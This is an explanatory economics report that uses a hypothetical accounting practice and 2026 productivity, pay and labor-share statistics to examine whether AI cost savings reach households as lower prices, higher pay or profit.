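# Measuring whether AI productivity gains reach household purchasing power

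## How a cost saving can reach a household, or fail to

Economists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to raise labor productivity, which is real output per hour worked. Households gain from that if their purchasing power, meaning what their income buys, rises. When AI lowers the cost of producing something, the saving can go to buyers as lower prices, to workers as higher pay, or to owners and suppliers as profit. Official statistics on prices, pay and profits provide evidence of where the saving goes, although statisticians did not design them to track it.

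A hypothetical accounting practice charges $100 to prepare a tax return. Each return costs the practice $90: two hours of staff time at $30 an hour, plus $30 for the office, software and everything else. The practice then buys an AI tool that does the data entry and the first round of checks. Staff time falls to an hour and twenty minutes, which costs $40. The tool costs $2 per return, and the other $30 is unchanged. Each return now costs $72, so the practice saves $18 per return, and its labor productivity has risen by 50%.

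| Where the $18 goes | Price | Pay per hour | Practice's profit | AI fee | Practice's markup | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before AI) | $100 | $30.00 | $10 | $0 | 1.11 | 60% |
| Lower price | $82 | $30.00 | $10 | $2 | 1.14 | 49% |
| Higher pay | $100 | $43.50 | $10 | $2 | 1.11 | 58% |
| Higher margin | $100 | $30.00 | $28 | $2 | 1.39 | 40% |
| Higher AI fee | $100 | $30.00 | $10 | $20 | 1.11 | 40% |

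A real practice would probably split the saving among several of these. The markup is price divided by marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit (here one more return, assuming each costs the same). The labor share is the fraction of the value of output that workers receive as compensation. Pass-through is the change in price divided by the change in marginal cost that caused it. It is 100 percent if the client gets the $18 and zero if the practice keeps it as margin. If the staff or the AI supplier gets the money, the practice's cost returns to $90, and to an outsider AI appears to have saved nothing.

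Rent is income above what it takes to keep a worker, a machine or a firm in its present use. If the partners would have carried on for $10 a return, the extra $18 is rent. The staff's extra $13.50 an hour may be rent too, if they would have stayed for $30, but it still raises their purchasing power. A gain therefore counts as passed on when buyers get lower prices or workers get higher pay, and as captured when owners or suppliers keep it as profit, whether or not it is rent.

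Two entries in the table are easy to misread. When the client gets the entire saving, the markup rises from 1.11 to 1.14 because the same $10 of profit is added to a smaller cost, and the labor share falls from 60 to 49 percent because each return needs less labor. The labor share can therefore fall even when firms cut prices substantially. In *AI's Relationship With Costs and Prices*, Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found slower price growth and falling labor shares together in AI-intensive American industries in 2022–2023, though they do not assert that AI was the cause.

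The client saves $18 per return because the practice pays its staff $20 less, for forty fewer minutes of work, and the AI supplier $2 more. If nobody employs the freed time, the staff lose $20 and households as a group are no better off. Households gain as a group when the staff use that time to produce something else. To keep all its staff busy on tax returns, the practice would need 50 percent more returns. Wages typically rise when workers become more productive, as the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* explains, but a firm with little growth in demand may cut its headcount.

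### What decides the split

In a competitive market, the client should get most of the saving. If a rival practice with the same tool offers the return for $85, a price of $100 will not last. Whether staff are paid more depends on whether they can bargain for it or leave for an employer who pays more. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names both conditions and adds that a firm may give workers shorter hours for the same pay, expand output and employment, or cut staff and keep the surplus.

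KPMG International, which coordinates the KPMG network of audit firms, told its auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on its savings from AI, and threatened to find another accountant. The fee fell 14 percent, from $416,000 for 2024 to $357,000 for 2025, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026). It is unclear how much of the cut came from AI, because KPMG also argued that its books were simple and that Grant Thornton already knew them well. Few clients know as much about the cost of an audit as KPMG does, and average audit fees rose in all but one European country in the year before November 2025. Because the client is a firm, a household gains only if KPMG charges less in turn.

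Of 219 smaller American accounting practices that used one vendor's billing software, 80 percent planned to raise fees in 2026 (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025). Forty percent gave rising costs as the main reason, and 18 percent gave better margins. In a poll covered by Accounting Today's *AI driving firms, clients to revisit pricing models*, 35 percent of accounting firms said that clients were questioning their pricing because of AI.

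Hourly rates are a poor guide to whether a cost saving reaches clients, because a practice's rate can rise while its clients' bills fall. The median rate at American practices rose nearly 7 percent over two years, to $170, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Efficiency Gains Push Accounting Firms to Reimagine Pricing*, but that doesn't show that practices kept the savings. If the practice in the example bills by the hour, its original $100 for two hours is $50 an hour. At that rate, an hour and twenty minutes brings in $66.67, which is less than the job now costs. To keep its $10 profit, the practice has to charge $61.50 an hour, which raises its rate by 23 percent but lowers the client's bill by 18 percent. Some firms are replacing hourly billing with prices based on what the work is worth to the client, so fewer hours no longer automatically mean a smaller bill.

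The AI supplier can also capture part of the saving, because most firms that adopt AI rent it from an outside provider, as Sonya Ravindranath Waddell and Weitz report from a survey of American executives. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that the price of AI covers the provider's computing costs and includes its markup. Only the markup counts as capture. If the practice's fee rose to $20 because the chips and electricity cost that much, there would never have been an $18 saving to capture.

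Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that customers are sensitive to price and switch easily between AI suppliers, which limits what suppliers can charge. They expect users to keep a large share of the benefit unless one supplier's models become much better than the rest. Their evidence comes from household subscriptions, nearly all at $30 a month or less, so the findings may not apply to the business contracts an accounting practice signs.

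Cheaper computing can even reduce the profits of firms that build products on AI models. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models a market with an AI provider, firms that build on its technology, and consumers. When computing costs fall, the provider's profit and the consumers' benefit always rise, but the profits of the firms in between fall if computing costs are still above a certain threshold and rise if they are below it. Thin profits among firms that use AI therefore do not prove that their customers got the whole saving.

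### When the saving stays as profit

Some of the profit from a cost saving reaches households. If the practice were a listed company, its $28 of profit would raise dividends or the share price, and people who hold shares directly or through a retirement account would gain. If a pension that promises a fixed benefit holds the shares, most of the gain goes to the employer, which has to contribute less. American households' share portfolios grew by $10.31 trillion in 2025, to $67.77 trillion, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). AI savings explain only part of that growth, and the size of that part is unknown.

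Payouts to shareholders reach households very unequally. About 56 percent of American families own some stock, counting funds and retirement accounts (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). But the poorer half of households by wealth held just 1.1 percent of corporate and mutual fund shares in early 2026, according to Federal Reserve data (FRED, 2026, *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*). If a company paid out $18 in proportion to those holdings, that half would receive about 20 cents, plus whatever came through its pensions. By contrast, a cut in the price of tax preparation reaches everyone who pays for it.

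A government can tax the profit from AI and spend the money on households, but the profit may at first be too small to compensate workers who lose wages. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a single company supplying AI that replaces some workers. When firms first adopt the AI, it is barely cheaper than the workers it replaces, so the supplier earns very little. At that stage, its profit grows roughly with the square of the productivity gain, while lost wages grow in direct proportion to the gain. The lost wages are therefore much larger than the profit when the gain is small, and taxing the profit cannot fully compensate the workers until AI becomes productive enough for the profit to exceed their losses.

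### Delays, and other shocks in the same data

Even a saving that eventually reaches households can take years to do so. Firms have to reorganize, connect systems and train people before they benefit from AI, and measured productivity can fall in the meantime, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. If the accounting practice spends $3,600 on setup and training, it needs 200 returns at $18 each to recover the money. Simone Lenzu, in Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), argues that inflation falls only if AI raises productivity faster than it raises the costs of adopting it. AI spending also pushes up the prices of things households buy, including consumer electronics, because data centers and device makers compete for the same memory chips.

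Surveys suggest that many firms were still early on this curve. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, nine in ten saw no effect from AI on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The Richmond Fed (2025) reported that in December 2025 American finance chiefs did not expect AI to bring measurable cost savings in 2026, though a forecast that old is weak evidence of what firms have since achieved with newer models. Some of the benefit may also never appear as a lower cost. The executives whom Waddell and Weitz describe saw gains mainly through innovation and demand. For example, an accountant who uses AI to find more deductions can sell a better service at the same price.

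Prices then lag behind costs. After oil became more expensive in 2026, about two-thirds of the 530 finance executives surveyed in the Richmond Fed's *CFOs Concerned About Inflation, Cost Pressures* (2026) had higher unit costs as a result, but only about a third of firms had raised their prices. The executives expected to pass on roughly 90 percent of the increase if oil averaged $120 a barrel for the rest of the year. Firms seem to pass on large, lasting cost changes more fully than small ones. They may well pass on cost cuts more slowly than cost increases, because delay reduces their profits when costs rise and adds to them when costs fall.

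Economy-wide figures are also hard to interpret because AI is only one of the things that affect them. In the third quarter of 2026, American labor productivity outside farming was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics release *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Real hourly compensation, which is hourly wages and benefits adjusted for consumer prices, rose only 0.7 percent. Labor's share of output was 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. From these figures, the gains appear to have gone to owners.

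But each has other possible causes. Higher oil prices and tariffs raise consumer prices, which lowers real pay even without AI. If prices rise 3 percent, the staff member on $30 an hour can buy only what $29.13 bought before. Fed governor Lisa Cook warned that demand from AI investment could add another price shock on top of those from tariffs and the Iran war, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026).

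Hiring also affects measured productivity. In the third quarter, output grew at a 4.9 percent annual rate while hours worked did not change, and employers added only 63,000 jobs a month. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggests that the productivity surge could explain the weak hiring, but the weak hiring could also explain the surge. A practice that delays replacing someone who left and asks the remaining staff to work faster through tax season will record higher output per hour for a while without any new technology. One quarter is also limited evidence, since an earlier estimate put productivity growth at 3.6 percent instead of 4.9 percent.

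Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most of the recent pickup in productivity predates generative AI. Soto and colleagues compare industries by AI exposure, the share of an industry's tasks that AI could do, which helps somewhat to isolate AI's effect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries, but the trends in all the groups have been fairly steady over time, so the gap may have little to do with AI. Lenzu warns that an overheating economy and one whose sustainable growth rate is rising can produce identical data, often for years.

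### Where each outcome shows up

If households pay for the tax return, a price cut appears in the consumer price index (CPI), which tracks the cost of a typical household's basket of goods and services over time. If the client is another firm, the cut appears first in a producer price index (PPI), which tracks the prices producers receive, and it reaches the CPI only when that firm lowers its own prices.

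Higher pay appears in real hourly compensation, but that measure is an average, and an average can move differently from the median. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that real median family income rose 7 percent between the 2022 and 2025 surveys, while the mean fell 6 percent.

A higher margin for the practice appears in its profits and markup, but economists have to estimate markups because firms do not publish their marginal costs. A higher fee to the AI supplier is even harder to detect. The supplier's profits are one sign of it. The price per token (the small chunk of text AI companies bill by) would be another, but Soto and colleagues publish no series for it because most pricing is private and posted rates may differ from what large customers pay.

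The labor share falls sharply in three of the four cases, so identifying who got the saving requires a second figure. At the accounting practice, a labor share of 49 percent with the price down to $82 means that clients got the saving. If the labor share is 40 percent and the price is still $100, either the practice or its AI supplier got it. The practice's markup distinguishes these two cases, since it is 1.39 if the partners kept the money and 1.11 if they paid it to the supplier.

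## Real pay and its link to productivity

What an hour of work buys depends on how much the worker produces in that hour, how much of the proceeds the worker receives, and how the price of what firms sell compares with the price of what households buy. An identity, meaning an equation that is true by definition, connects them. Total compensation equals the labor share times the value of output, and the value of output equals the quantity produced times the output price. Dividing by hours worked gives pay per hour, and dividing again by a consumer price index gives real pay:

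real hourly compensation = labor productivity × labor share × (output price ÷ consumer price)

Before AI, the accounting practice's staff complete half a tax return an hour, a return sells for $100, and the labor share is 60 percent, so their pay is 0.5 × $100 × 60 percent, or $30 an hour. When the practice adopts AI and passes on the whole saving, they complete three-quarters of a return an hour, the price falls to $82, and the labor share falls to 48.8 percent. Productivity has risen 50 percent, but their pay is still $30 an hour, and they gain only when they buy tax returns. If every firm cut its prices by 18 percent, though, $30 would buy what $36.59 bought before, so real pay would be 22 percent higher without a raise.

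For small changes, the percentage growth in real pay is roughly productivity growth, plus growth in the labor share, plus output price inflation, minus consumer price inflation.

### The gap in 2026

Real hourly compensation grew 1.7 percentage points more slowly than productivity in the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's revised release. The labor share fell 1.2 percentage points, or 2.2 percent, from about 53.9 percent to a record low of 52.7 percent a year later. The starting figure comes from index levels that BLS published in November. Hourly compensation rose 4.2 percent before inflation and 0.7 percent after it, which implies that consumer prices rose about 3.5 percent. Output prices rose about 4.1 percent.

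| | Four quarters to Q3 2026 | Effect on $30 an hour | 2017 to Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | +2.4% | +72 cents | +21.9% |
| Labor share | −2.2% | −66 cents | −6.3% |
| Output price ÷ consumer price | +0.5% | +15 cents | −3.1% |
| Real hourly compensation | +0.7% | +21 cents | +10.8% |

Over the past year, the fall in the labor share accounts for more than the whole gap. Prices moved slightly in workers' favor, because what American firms sell rose in price faster than what households buy. Since 2017 prices have worked against workers. About two-thirds of the shortfall in pay over that period comes from the labor share and one-third from consumer prices rising faster than output prices. (The last column uses the November figures, and over so many years the percentages multiply instead of adding.)

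Oil is probably why output prices rose faster than consumer prices in 2026, which helped real pay. The output price covers exports but not imports, and the CPI does the reverse. When oil becomes more expensive, American producers earn more per barrel, which raises the output price. More expensive oil also lowers the labor share, because most of the extra revenue goes to the producers' owners. The gap between real pay and productivity is therefore more certain than its split between the labor share and prices. The gap can be calculated without the split, because the labor share multiplied by the output price is unit labor cost, the pay per unit of output. Unit labor costs rose 1.8 percent and consumer prices rose 3.5 percent, which gives the same 1.7-point gap.

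Even the size of the gap is provisional. In November BLS estimated that productivity had risen 2.1 percent and real pay 1.0 percent, a gap of 1.1 points. A month later its estimate of the gap was one and a half times as large. Estimates of second-quarter pay changed more. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported in August that real hourly compensation had fallen 3.1 percent. BLS revised the fall to 1.9 percent in November, and its December revision to hourly pay implies a fall of nearly 3 percent. These are annual rates, which show the change if one quarter's pace continued for a year. Over the four quarters ending in the second quarter, real pay rose 1.1 percent on the November figures, so headlines about falling pay and rising pay could both have been accurate.

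### Choices that change the answer

The first choice to check in measuring real pay is the price index. *Productivity and Pay* (Stansbury and Summers, 2017) uses a version of the CPI because it covers only what households buy for themselves, while the PCE index also counts some health care that employers and governments buy for them. But the PCE index accounts for shoppers switching products as prices change, and its data, which come from businesses, may be more reliable. The CPI has usually risen a few tenths of a percentage point a year faster. With a gap of 0.3 points a year, real pay measured with the CPI would be about 3 percent lower after a decade than if measured with the PCE index.

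Data from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), which publishes the best-known chart of productivity and pay, show how much the choice of price index can matter. The EPI data that Stansbury and Summers used showed 12 percent growth in typical workers' pay between 1973 and 2016. At the time, EPI adjusted for inflation with an older CPI series. It now uses a chained series, which allows for consumers switching between products (*Productivity and pay indexes*, 2025), and its current figures show growth of about 21 percent over the same years. Other data revisions may explain part of the difference, but the index probably explains most of it.

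Adjusting pay for consumer prices is the right way to measure what workers can buy. Adjusting it for output prices is better for judging whether employers share their gains, because an employer compares the cost of an hour's work with the price of what that hour produces. Adjusted for output prices, hourly compensation rose only about 0.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

BLS's measure is also a mean, which can rise faster than a typical worker's pay. From 1973 to 2016 labor productivity rose 75 percent, while median compensation rose 11 percent. In 2025 average real hourly compensation rose 1.4 percent, but the real wages of low-wage workers fell 0.3 percent, according to *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* (Gould and Fast, 2026). Middle- and high-wage workers had modest gains.

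Benefits grew as a share of compensation after the Second World War, especially in the 1960s and 1970s, so comparing productivity with wages alone exaggerates the gap between productivity and pay. But compensation can overstate gains in purchasing power. If an employer's health premiums rise from $3 to $4 per hour worked and the coverage stays the same, compensation rises by $1 an hour but the worker has no more to spend. To correct for this, EPI's series deflates the health insurance part of pay with a health care price index.

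A household's income can fall even when hourly pay rises, if its members work fewer hours. Hours worked in American nonfarm businesses rose 0.2 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If the adult population grew faster than that, hours per adult fell, and real labor income per adult rose by less than 0.7 percent.

Pay and productivity are much less closely linked within a single industry. American manufacturing productivity fell 0.1 percent over the same four quarters, yet real pay there rose 1.7 percent, more than in nonfarm business as a whole. Manufacturers have to pay roughly what their workers could earn elsewhere, whatever happens to their own productivity. An industry that adopts AI quickly may therefore pass little of its gain to its own workers, so their pay is a poor test of whether the gain reached households.

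### When average pay rises and nobody gets a raise

Average pay also changes when the mix of workers changes, which economists call a composition effect. Suppose the accounting practice has six seniors on $36 an hour and four juniors on $21, which averages $30. AI takes over much of the juniors' data entry, and when two juniors leave, the practice doesn't replace them. The average for the remaining eight workers is $32.25, which is 7.5 percent higher, although no individual earns more.

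If the eight produce as much as the ten did, output per hour is up 25 percent. The practice's total pay bill is 14 percent lower, even though the rises in average pay and output per hour make it look as if the staff received a modest part of the gain. With the price of a return unchanged, the labor share falls by the same percentage as the pay bill, so it is a useful check on any rise in average pay.

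The pandemic produced a large composition effect. Low-paid service workers lost their jobs in far greater numbers than office workers, and EPI's index of typical pay jumped 5 percent in the second quarter of 2020, then lost about two-fifths of that gain in the next quarter. Measured productivity also jumped. In *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Economic Innovation Group, 2026), Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago attributes the pandemic swing in productivity mostly to composition and to changes in how intensively firms used their capacity.

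It is less clear whether AI is now having the same effect. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, found the opposite in data that end in 2023. In industries that used AI heavily, the hours of workers under 25, relative to those of workers aged 25 to 44, grew about 2.8 percentage points a year faster than in other industries. Young workers' relative hourly pay fell by about 1.5 points a year. More young workers on lower pay would have pulled average pay down. Few firms used AI at the time, and Highfill and Samuels treat the results as a reason for more research, not as proof that AI raised demand for young workers.

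Hiring has since slowed. Many workers who changed jobs after the pandemic have stayed in those jobs and become better at them, Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics told Marketplace (*Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up*, 2026). A workforce with fewer newcomers has a higher average wage even if raises are small. The Employment Cost Index, another BLS series, avoids much of this composition effect because it tracks pay for a fixed mix of jobs. When average compensation rises faster than the index, that is a sign of a composition effect.

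### Does pay still follow productivity?

Stansbury and Summers agree with EPI that American pay has fallen far behind productivity since the 1970s, but disagree with it about whether faster productivity growth would still raise pay.

The Economic Policy Institute's *The Productivity–Pay Gap* measures pay as the average compensation of production and nonsupervisory workers, a group that makes up roughly 80 percent of the private-sector workforce and excludes highly paid managers. It compares this with net productivity for the whole economy, which is output per hour after subtracting depreciation, the value that equipment loses with age and use. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' headline productivity figure covers only nonfarm business, about three-quarters of GDP, and does not subtract depreciation. Subtracting it may matter more as firms buy AI hardware, because output that only replaces worn-out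 chips is not income anyone can spend.

Productivity and typical pay rose more or less together from 1948 until the 1970s. Between late 1979 and late 2016, productivity grew 1.4 percent a year and typical pay 0.5 percent. EPI blames policy, including tolerance of high unemployment, smaller and rarer increases in the federal minimum wage, and labor law that did not keep up with employers' hostility to unions. *Wages, Inequality, and the Roots of America’s Affordability Crisis*, published by the teachers' union AFT, calculates that a full-time worker on the median wage would earn almost $23,000 more a year if pay had kept pace with productivity since 1979. That figure assumes productivity would have grown just as fast if workers had received a larger share.

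Stansbury and Summers asked whether pay grows faster when productivity does. They estimated how growth in real pay varied with productivity growth, holding unemployment constant and averaging both growth rates over the same three years to allow for delays. A coefficient of 1 would mean that an extra percentage point of productivity growth goes with an extra point of pay growth, while 0 would mean that pay growth does not vary with productivity growth.

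| Pay measure | Period | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median compensation | 1975–2015 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Production and nonsupervisory | 1975–2015 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Average compensation | 1975–2015 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Average compensation | 2000–2015 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

The margin of error on the coefficient for median pay runs from about 0.4 to just over 1, so these estimates rule out a broken link between pay and productivity but not a weak one. Comparing pay with productivity in the same year only lowers the coefficient to 0.33, which suggests that pay takes several years to catch up. One year of weak pay growth in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that workers will never share in the gains.

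Pay can respond to productivity and still fall behind it. From 1973 to 2016, productivity grew about 1.3 percent a year. If each point of productivity growth added 0.73 points to median pay growth, that would have added about 0.95 points a year. Median pay actually grew about 0.25 percent a year, so something else must have subtracted about 0.7 points. Stansbury and Summers list globalization, weaker institutions and market power among the possible causes. In the 2018 version of their paper, they conclude that faster productivity growth would probably raise median and average pay close to one for one.

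The Economic Policy Institute's *New paper on pay-productivity link does not overturn EPI findings*, which focused on production and nonsupervisory workers, replied that a coefficient describes what happens when nothing else changes, and much else did change. Adding the level of unemployment to an earlier version of the calculation lowered the coefficient from 0.6 to 0.5, and leaving out the late 1990s, when productivity and wages both accelerated, lowered it to a statistically insignificant 0.3. Unemployment also averaged about 1.8 points higher after 1975 than before 1973, which by itself would predict slower pay growth.

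EPI's estimate of 0.5 is almost the same as the 0.53 in the table, so the two sides' disagreement is not really about the numbers. The late 1990s result does weaken the case for a dependable link. But leaving out a boom also removes much of the variation needed to measure a link, so a statistically insignificant 0.3 does not show that there is none. EPI's main point is about policy. It regards productivity growth as necessary for broad wage growth but insufficient when workers have little bargaining power.

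The years since then fit both accounts. Unemployment has mostly been below 5 percent, apart from the pandemic, and in EPI's own series typical pay grew 1.1 percent a year from late 2016 to early 2026, while productivity grew 1.7 percent. The ratio of pay growth to productivity growth was much higher than in the previous four decades, but it fell in the year to the first quarter of 2026, when pay rose 1.2 percent and productivity rose 2.9 percent.

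For AI, the crucial assumption is that a new technology raises productivity without also weakening workers' position. Stansbury and Summers tested this for earlier technology. If technical progress had caused the gap between pay and productivity, the gap should have widened fastest when productivity grew fastest. They found no such pattern in the gap between median and mean pay, and little sign of one in the labor share, except after 2000. That exception is a concern because it covers the most recent period, when the labor share began to fall. If AI replaces workers more directly than earlier software did, a coefficient from 1975–2015 will overstate how much of the gain reaches pay.

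### How much of the growth is due to AI

American labor productivity grew about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, according to Syverson. That 0.7-point acceleration includes the effects of AI and everything else that changed. If it lasted ten years, GDP per person would be 7 percent higher than otherwise. But 2.2 percent is also the average since 1947, and productivity grew nearly 3 percent a year in the boom of 1995–2004.

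The timing suggests that AI did not start the acceleration, which began when AI investment was still tiny relative to the economy and just after a pandemic surge in new businesses and job changes. Federal Reserve economists reached a similar judgment, as the previous section described. Musalem (2026), president of the St. Louis Fed, gives more weight to many kinds of automation, which firms bought because labor and other costs were rising quickly. Martin points to spending on equipment and research, and to longer job tenure. AI could have taken over as a cause more recently, which Syverson considers more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts.

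Comparing industries gives more direct evidence about AI. Syverson compared the change in each sector's contribution to productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25 with the employment-weighted share of its firms using AI. Sectors that used more AI tended to have larger increases, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. It is weak mainly because retail's contribution rose sharply even though the sector used little AI. Excluding retail more than doubles the correlation, but Syverson warns that dropping a sector because it doesn't fit makes the result statistically shaky.

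Highfill and Samuels found a stronger effect. They compared industries in the top quarter of AI use in 2022 with all other industries, before and after the end of 2021. Labor productivity growth in the AI-intensive group was 1.3 points a year higher than the earlier pattern would predict. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by growth in labor, capital and purchased inputs, was 2.1 points higher.

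On average, labor productivity in AI-intensive industries grew 2.9 percent a year up to 2021 and 3.0 percent a year in 2022–2023, while in other industries its growth slowed from 1.2 percent a year to zero. Nearly all of the estimated 1.3-point difference therefore comes from a slowdown in industries that used little AI, which AI is unlikely to have caused. The evidence that AI raised productivity is stronger for total factor productivity, whose growth in AI-intensive industries rose from 0.7 to 2.0 percent a year.

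Such a large effect is also hard to believe because only about 5 percent of American firms reported using AI in 2022. If firms using AI produced a tenth of an industry's output, their productivity would have had to grow 13 percentage points faster each year to raise the whole industry's productivity growth by 1.3 points. When Highfill and Samuels instead defined AI-intensive industries by their AI use in 2018, both effects shrank by more than half and neither was statistically significant. They describe the results as preliminary.

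Fed officials have been reluctant to treat the acceleration as lasting. In May 2026 Musalem said that AI had plausibly contributed to recent gains but was unlikely to be the only cause. St. Louis Fed staff had used a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of fast and slow productivity growth to estimate a 25 percent probability that the economy was in a fast period in the first quarter. Growth has been faster since then, so a new estimate might well be higher, but it still would not identify AI as the cause.

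Expectations are much stronger than this evidence. Most economists in a survey published by Indeed Hiring Lab expect AI to raise American productivity moderately or substantially. The Economic Policy Institute's *A hot economy for billionaires, but not for everyone else* goes further and calls AI the main driver of the economy's current strength, with the rewards going to billionaires. AI can drive growth through data center spending and rising share prices before it makes the average worker more productive.

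Official figures could also understate AI's contribution. If the accounting practice's staff spend 120 hours reorganizing their work around the new tool, BLS counts the hours but no output, even though the new way of working is an investment, like a new office. Syverson, with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, found that this undercounting can last more than a decade for a major technology. Later the figures overstate productivity growth, because firms use the investment to produce more but the statistics don't count it as an input. The early undercount matters less for purchasing power, because households can't spend the value of the reorganization until it brings in income.

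Even a generous assumption about AI implies a small effect on pay so far. If AI caused the whole 0.7-point acceleration, the coefficients of 0.40 and 0.73 imply that it would have added between 0.3 and 0.5 points a year to real pay growth, or 8 to 15 cents on a $30 hourly wage. If AI caused a quarter of the acceleration, the effect would be 2 to 4 cents. For comparison, BLS's revision between November and December changed its estimate of annual real pay growth by 0.3 points, or 9 cents on the same wage.

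## Labor's share of income

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, the fall in the labor share accounted for more than the whole gap between pay and productivity. BLS calculates the share with both pay and output in current dollars, so the choice of price index, which greatly affects real pay, does not affect the share, though other measurement choices do.

Like BLS's productivity figure, the series covers only nonfarm business, which leaves out government, nonprofits, households and farms. As Giandrea and Sprague explain in *Estimating the U.S. labor share* (2017), the data on employees' pay come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts. BEA starts from a census of payroll records and adds benefits such as health insurance. Most data on benefits arrive only once a year, so BEA projects them for recent quarters. Self-employed people have no payroll,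 so BLS assumes they earn as much per hour as employees. Output is measured as value added, or sales minus what firms buy from other firms.

Labor's share of income stayed roughly between 60 and 65 percent for decades after the Second World War and began falling in 2001, the Fed's Michael Barr said in a speech covered by EconoTimes in *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The share was 63.9 percent in the first quarter of 2000 and 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. It fell to a record low of 52.7 percent in the third quarter, so workers now receive $11.20 less of every $100 of output than they did in early 2000.

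BLS also revises past values of the labor share. Giandrea and Sprague put the late-2016 share at 58.4 percent, but by 2026 BLS's figures since 2010 were mostly between 54 and 57 percent, according to Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). Comparing a figure from an old article with a current one can therefore exaggerate the fall.

The share also moves with the business cycle. After a recession it typically drops by about 1.3 points in three quarters, because output recovers before wages do. Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, points out in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that the recent fall is unusual because unemployment has been low. Workers can usually push for higher pay when employers are short of staff.

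### The 49.6 percent figure

In December 2026 several news outlets published a lower number. Workers received 49.6 percent of gross domestic income (GDI) in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), which cites Commerce Department data. GDI is all the income from producing the country's output: pay, profits, interest and rent, plus depreciation and taxes on production.

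This measure covers the whole economy. Government and nonprofits spend most of their value added on pay, which raises the share, while housing generates rent and almost no wages, which lowers it. It also counts only employees' pay as labor income, and none of what the self-employed earn. These differences partly cancel out, so the two measures are close mostly by coincidence.

BEA's other figures suggest a share slightly above 49.6 percent. DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, calculated 50.4 percent for the second quarter from the national accounts. The growth rates in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) imply that GDI rose about 1.5 percent in the third quarter, before adjusting for inflation. BLS's figures imply that compensation in nonfarm businesses rose about 0.7 percent. If all compensation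 grew at that rate, the share would have been 50.0 percent. It would have fallen to 49.6 percent only if compensation had stopped growing or BEA had revised the second quarter. Second-quarter pay was lower than first estimated, but that explains only about 0.1 percentage points of the difference. It is therefore safer to describe the share as "about half" than as "less than half".

International Business Times also reports that workers may receive less than half of gross domestic income in 2026. This would be the first such year since 1929, not the first on record as the article says, because BEA's annual series begins in 1929 at 49.5 percent. The St. Louis Fed republishes the series as FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*. The annual share fell from 53.0 percent in 2021 to 50.9 percent in 2025.

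Rising corporate profits account for about two-thirds of the longer decline in labor's share. Between 1980 and the third quarter of 2025, compensation fell from 58 to 51.4 percent of GDI while corporate profits rose from 7.2 to 11.7 percent, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026). The rest of the decline went to other kinds of income, some of which nobody can spend.

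### What the measures count as labor and capital

The income of self-employed people is partly pay for their work and partly a return on their investment, as Mullin (2019) notes in *Three Measures of Labor's Share*. Suppose a self-employed tax preparer works 2,000 hours a year and clears $100,000. If employees average $30 an hour, BLS counts $60,000 of this as labor income and $40,000 as capital income. If an AI tool then lets her serve more clients in the same hours and she clears $130,000, BLS still counts only $60,000 as labor income. The extra $30,000 is counted as capital income, even though it went to a working household.

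The assumption has also failed in the opposite direction. For 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, the pay that BLS assigned to the self-employed exceeded their entire income, which implies that their businesses earned a negative return. DiSalvo and York estimate that the share of self-employment income BLS treats as capital income has risen from less than a fifth in 1990 to about half today. Giandrea and Sprague describe a 2013 study by Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin that attributed about a third of the decline in the labor share to this assumption.

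Looking only at corporations avoids the problem, but some corporate profit is pay for the owners' work. Changes in tax law encouraged many American business owners to switch to legal forms in which they pay personal income tax on the firm's earnings. Owners who also work in the firm can then take part of their pay as profit. Bernstein reports an estimate by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that this relabeling explains about a third of the fall in the corporate labor share since 2000. The one-third estimate from Elsby and colleagues is for a different series, so the two can't be added together.

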